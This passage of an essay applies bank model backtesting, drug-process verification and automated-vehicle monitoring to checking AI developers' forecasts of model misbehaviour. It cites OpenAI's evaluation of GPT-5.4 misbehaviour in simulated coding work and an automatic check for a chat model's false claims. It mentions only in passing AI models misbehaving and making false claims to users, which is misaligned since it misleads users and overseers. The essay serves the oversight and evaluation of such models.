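These percentages assume that each forecast succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that the 20 categories form four groups of five, and that everything in a group succeeds or fails together because of a shared fault, such as a broken mock tool. There will then be five or more misses whenever at least one group fails. For a good method the chance of that is

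1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

and for a method with a 30% miss rate it is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

The test catches the bad method as often as it did when forecasts were independent, but the false-alarm rate has risen from 4% to 34%. Five misses used to be about 18 times as likely with the bad method as with the good one. They are now only about twice as likely, so they are much weaker evidence of which kind of method the developer has.

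Real categories are rarely tied together so strictly. If the average correlation between misses is ρ, a rough guide to how many independent forecasts n categories are worth is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the forecast errors for 20 categories have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information as four independent errors. OpenAI's results suggest that errors often share causes. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4, and every forecast that was off by more than a factor of two was too low.

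Banks have the same difficulty. The Committee's probabilities assume 250 independent days, but large losses tend to cluster when markets are turbulent.

A developer can reduce the problem by recording the likely cause of each miss. If one broken tool caused eight misses, the developer needs to repair it and rerun the evaluation, but eight misses with different causes suggest that the whole approach is weak. More releases also provide more independent evidence than more categories, though successive releases that use the same environment will share some of its faults.

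### Who has to act

The Basel rule requires the supervisor to respond when predictions and outcomes differ. General US guidance on bank models leaves more to the bank. From 2011, the main document was a letter known as SR 11-7, until three US regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what happened. If errors persistently exceed limits the bank has set, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", or criticism by experts with enough knowledge, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about changes. It says banks should also check models bought from vendors against outcomes, which would be good advice for an AI developer that uses another company's grader.

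None of this is binding. The OCC, which regulates national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it will not criticize banks for failing to follow the guidance. Regulators can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it violates the law or engages in an unsafe practice. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them. Its principles are still a sensible starting point for AI evaluation, but a developer can't claim that bank regulators have endorsed them for that purpose.

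Drug factories have a similar problem, because a process that made good tablets at first can drift as machines wear out and suppliers change. The FDA's 2011 guidance on process validation therefore adds a stage called continued process verification, in which the company collects production data and checks it for unwanted changes for as long as it makes the drug. The guidance recommends heavier sampling at first, until the company knows how much results normally vary. An AI developer could likewise audit its first few releases more heavily and cut back once it knows the usual size of its forecast errors.

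When a batch fails or a result has no explanation, the manufacturer must investigate, even if it has already shipped the batch. The investigation must cover other batches and products that the same fault may have affected. This resembles the last step of the re-validation cycle, in which the chat developer revisits earlier decisions. The FDA inspects factories and can take action against companies that neglect these duties.

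UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can steer and control their speed within a lane without the driver's input. It gives the manufacturer the first duty to monitor safety-related incidents that the system causes, deal with any safety gaps, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. Under UN guidelines on validating automated driving, monitoring in service should also confirm the safety assessment made before release and supply new traffic situations for future tests.

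The same guidelines include criteria for judging the simulation tools that manufacturers use in place of some road tests. The criteria cover what a tool can represent, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users have the right skills and procedures, and whether it suits the vehicle's intended conditions. The manufacturer has to compare the simulation with physical tests, and an assessor reviews the evidence.

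The closest equivalent of a physical test for OpenAI's simulated tools was comparing GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in simulated and real coding work. To meet a standard like this, OpenAI would have to repeat that comparison whenever the tools change.

| Field | Who acts first when prediction and outcome differ | What an authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank trading models (Basel) | The bank documents and explains each exception | Raise the bank's capital requirement or forbid the model |
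| Bank models in general (US guidance) | The bank decides whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop | Nothing under the guidance itself, but it can act on unsafe practices |
| Drug manufacturing | The manufacturer investigates, including other batches | Inspect the factory and take enforcement action |
| Automated vehicles | The manufacturer corrects the problem and reports critical incidents | Withdraw the vehicle's approval |
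| Advanced AI models (Code of Practice) | The developer updates its Model Report and, if necessary, restricts or withdraws the model | The AI Office can use the Commission's powers under the AI Act |

Only the Basel rule sets a threshold for misses that automatically triggers consequences for the forecasting organisation. It can do this because every bank predicts the same kind of quantity with the same coverage. An AI regulator would have to standardise what developers forecast before setting a similar threshold. Until then, a developer can set its own threshold and give it to an outside body before each release.

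### When models are replaced before the outcomes arrive

One objection to re-validation is that AI models don't stay in use for long. OpenAI's study covered four releases in about seven months. If a developer replaces a model before the outcomes are in, it seems too late to learn that the forecast was wrong.

The delay is short for common behaviours, since OpenAI's outcome window closed 21 days after release. It is longer for the chat developer. Suppose the developer releases a model every 60 days, counts outcomes for 90 days after each release, and needs another 15 days to finish the audit. On day 105, it learns how the first forecast turned out. By then it has released the second model, on day 60, but not the third, which is due on day 120. The latest audited forecast available for each release decision is therefore from two models earlier.

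That record is still useful because the developer is checking the method, which it will keep using after the model is gone. The first model's result comes too late to change the decision about that model, but the developer can use it to adjust the margin it applies to the third. Bank supervisors similarly learn something about a bank's risk model from a year of past portfolios, even though the portfolio changes every day.

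The reply only works if the method stays in use for longer than the outcomes take to arrive, and developers change their pipelines often. A developer that improves its pipeline can run the old version alongside the new one for a release or two, so that the record continues. The developer also has to assume that errors on past models are a fair guide to errors on the next, which is least certain when a model has new tools or training. For harms that take a year to surface, such as those from faulty code in a payment system, a developer could release six generations of models before it learned anything.

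Replacing a model also cuts its outcome window short. The developer can keep serving the old model to a small random share of users until the window closes. For a product with a million replies a day, 1% of traffic would supply 10,000 replies a day, which is plenty for an audit. The developer should not do this if it withdrew the old model because of a safety problem.

The Federal Reserve guidance recognizes that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, it advises limiting the model's use, monitoring it more closely, or both. The chat developer could likewise leave the automatic check on for the first three weeks after each release and turn it off only if an early audit that includes the false claims the check caught supports the forecast.
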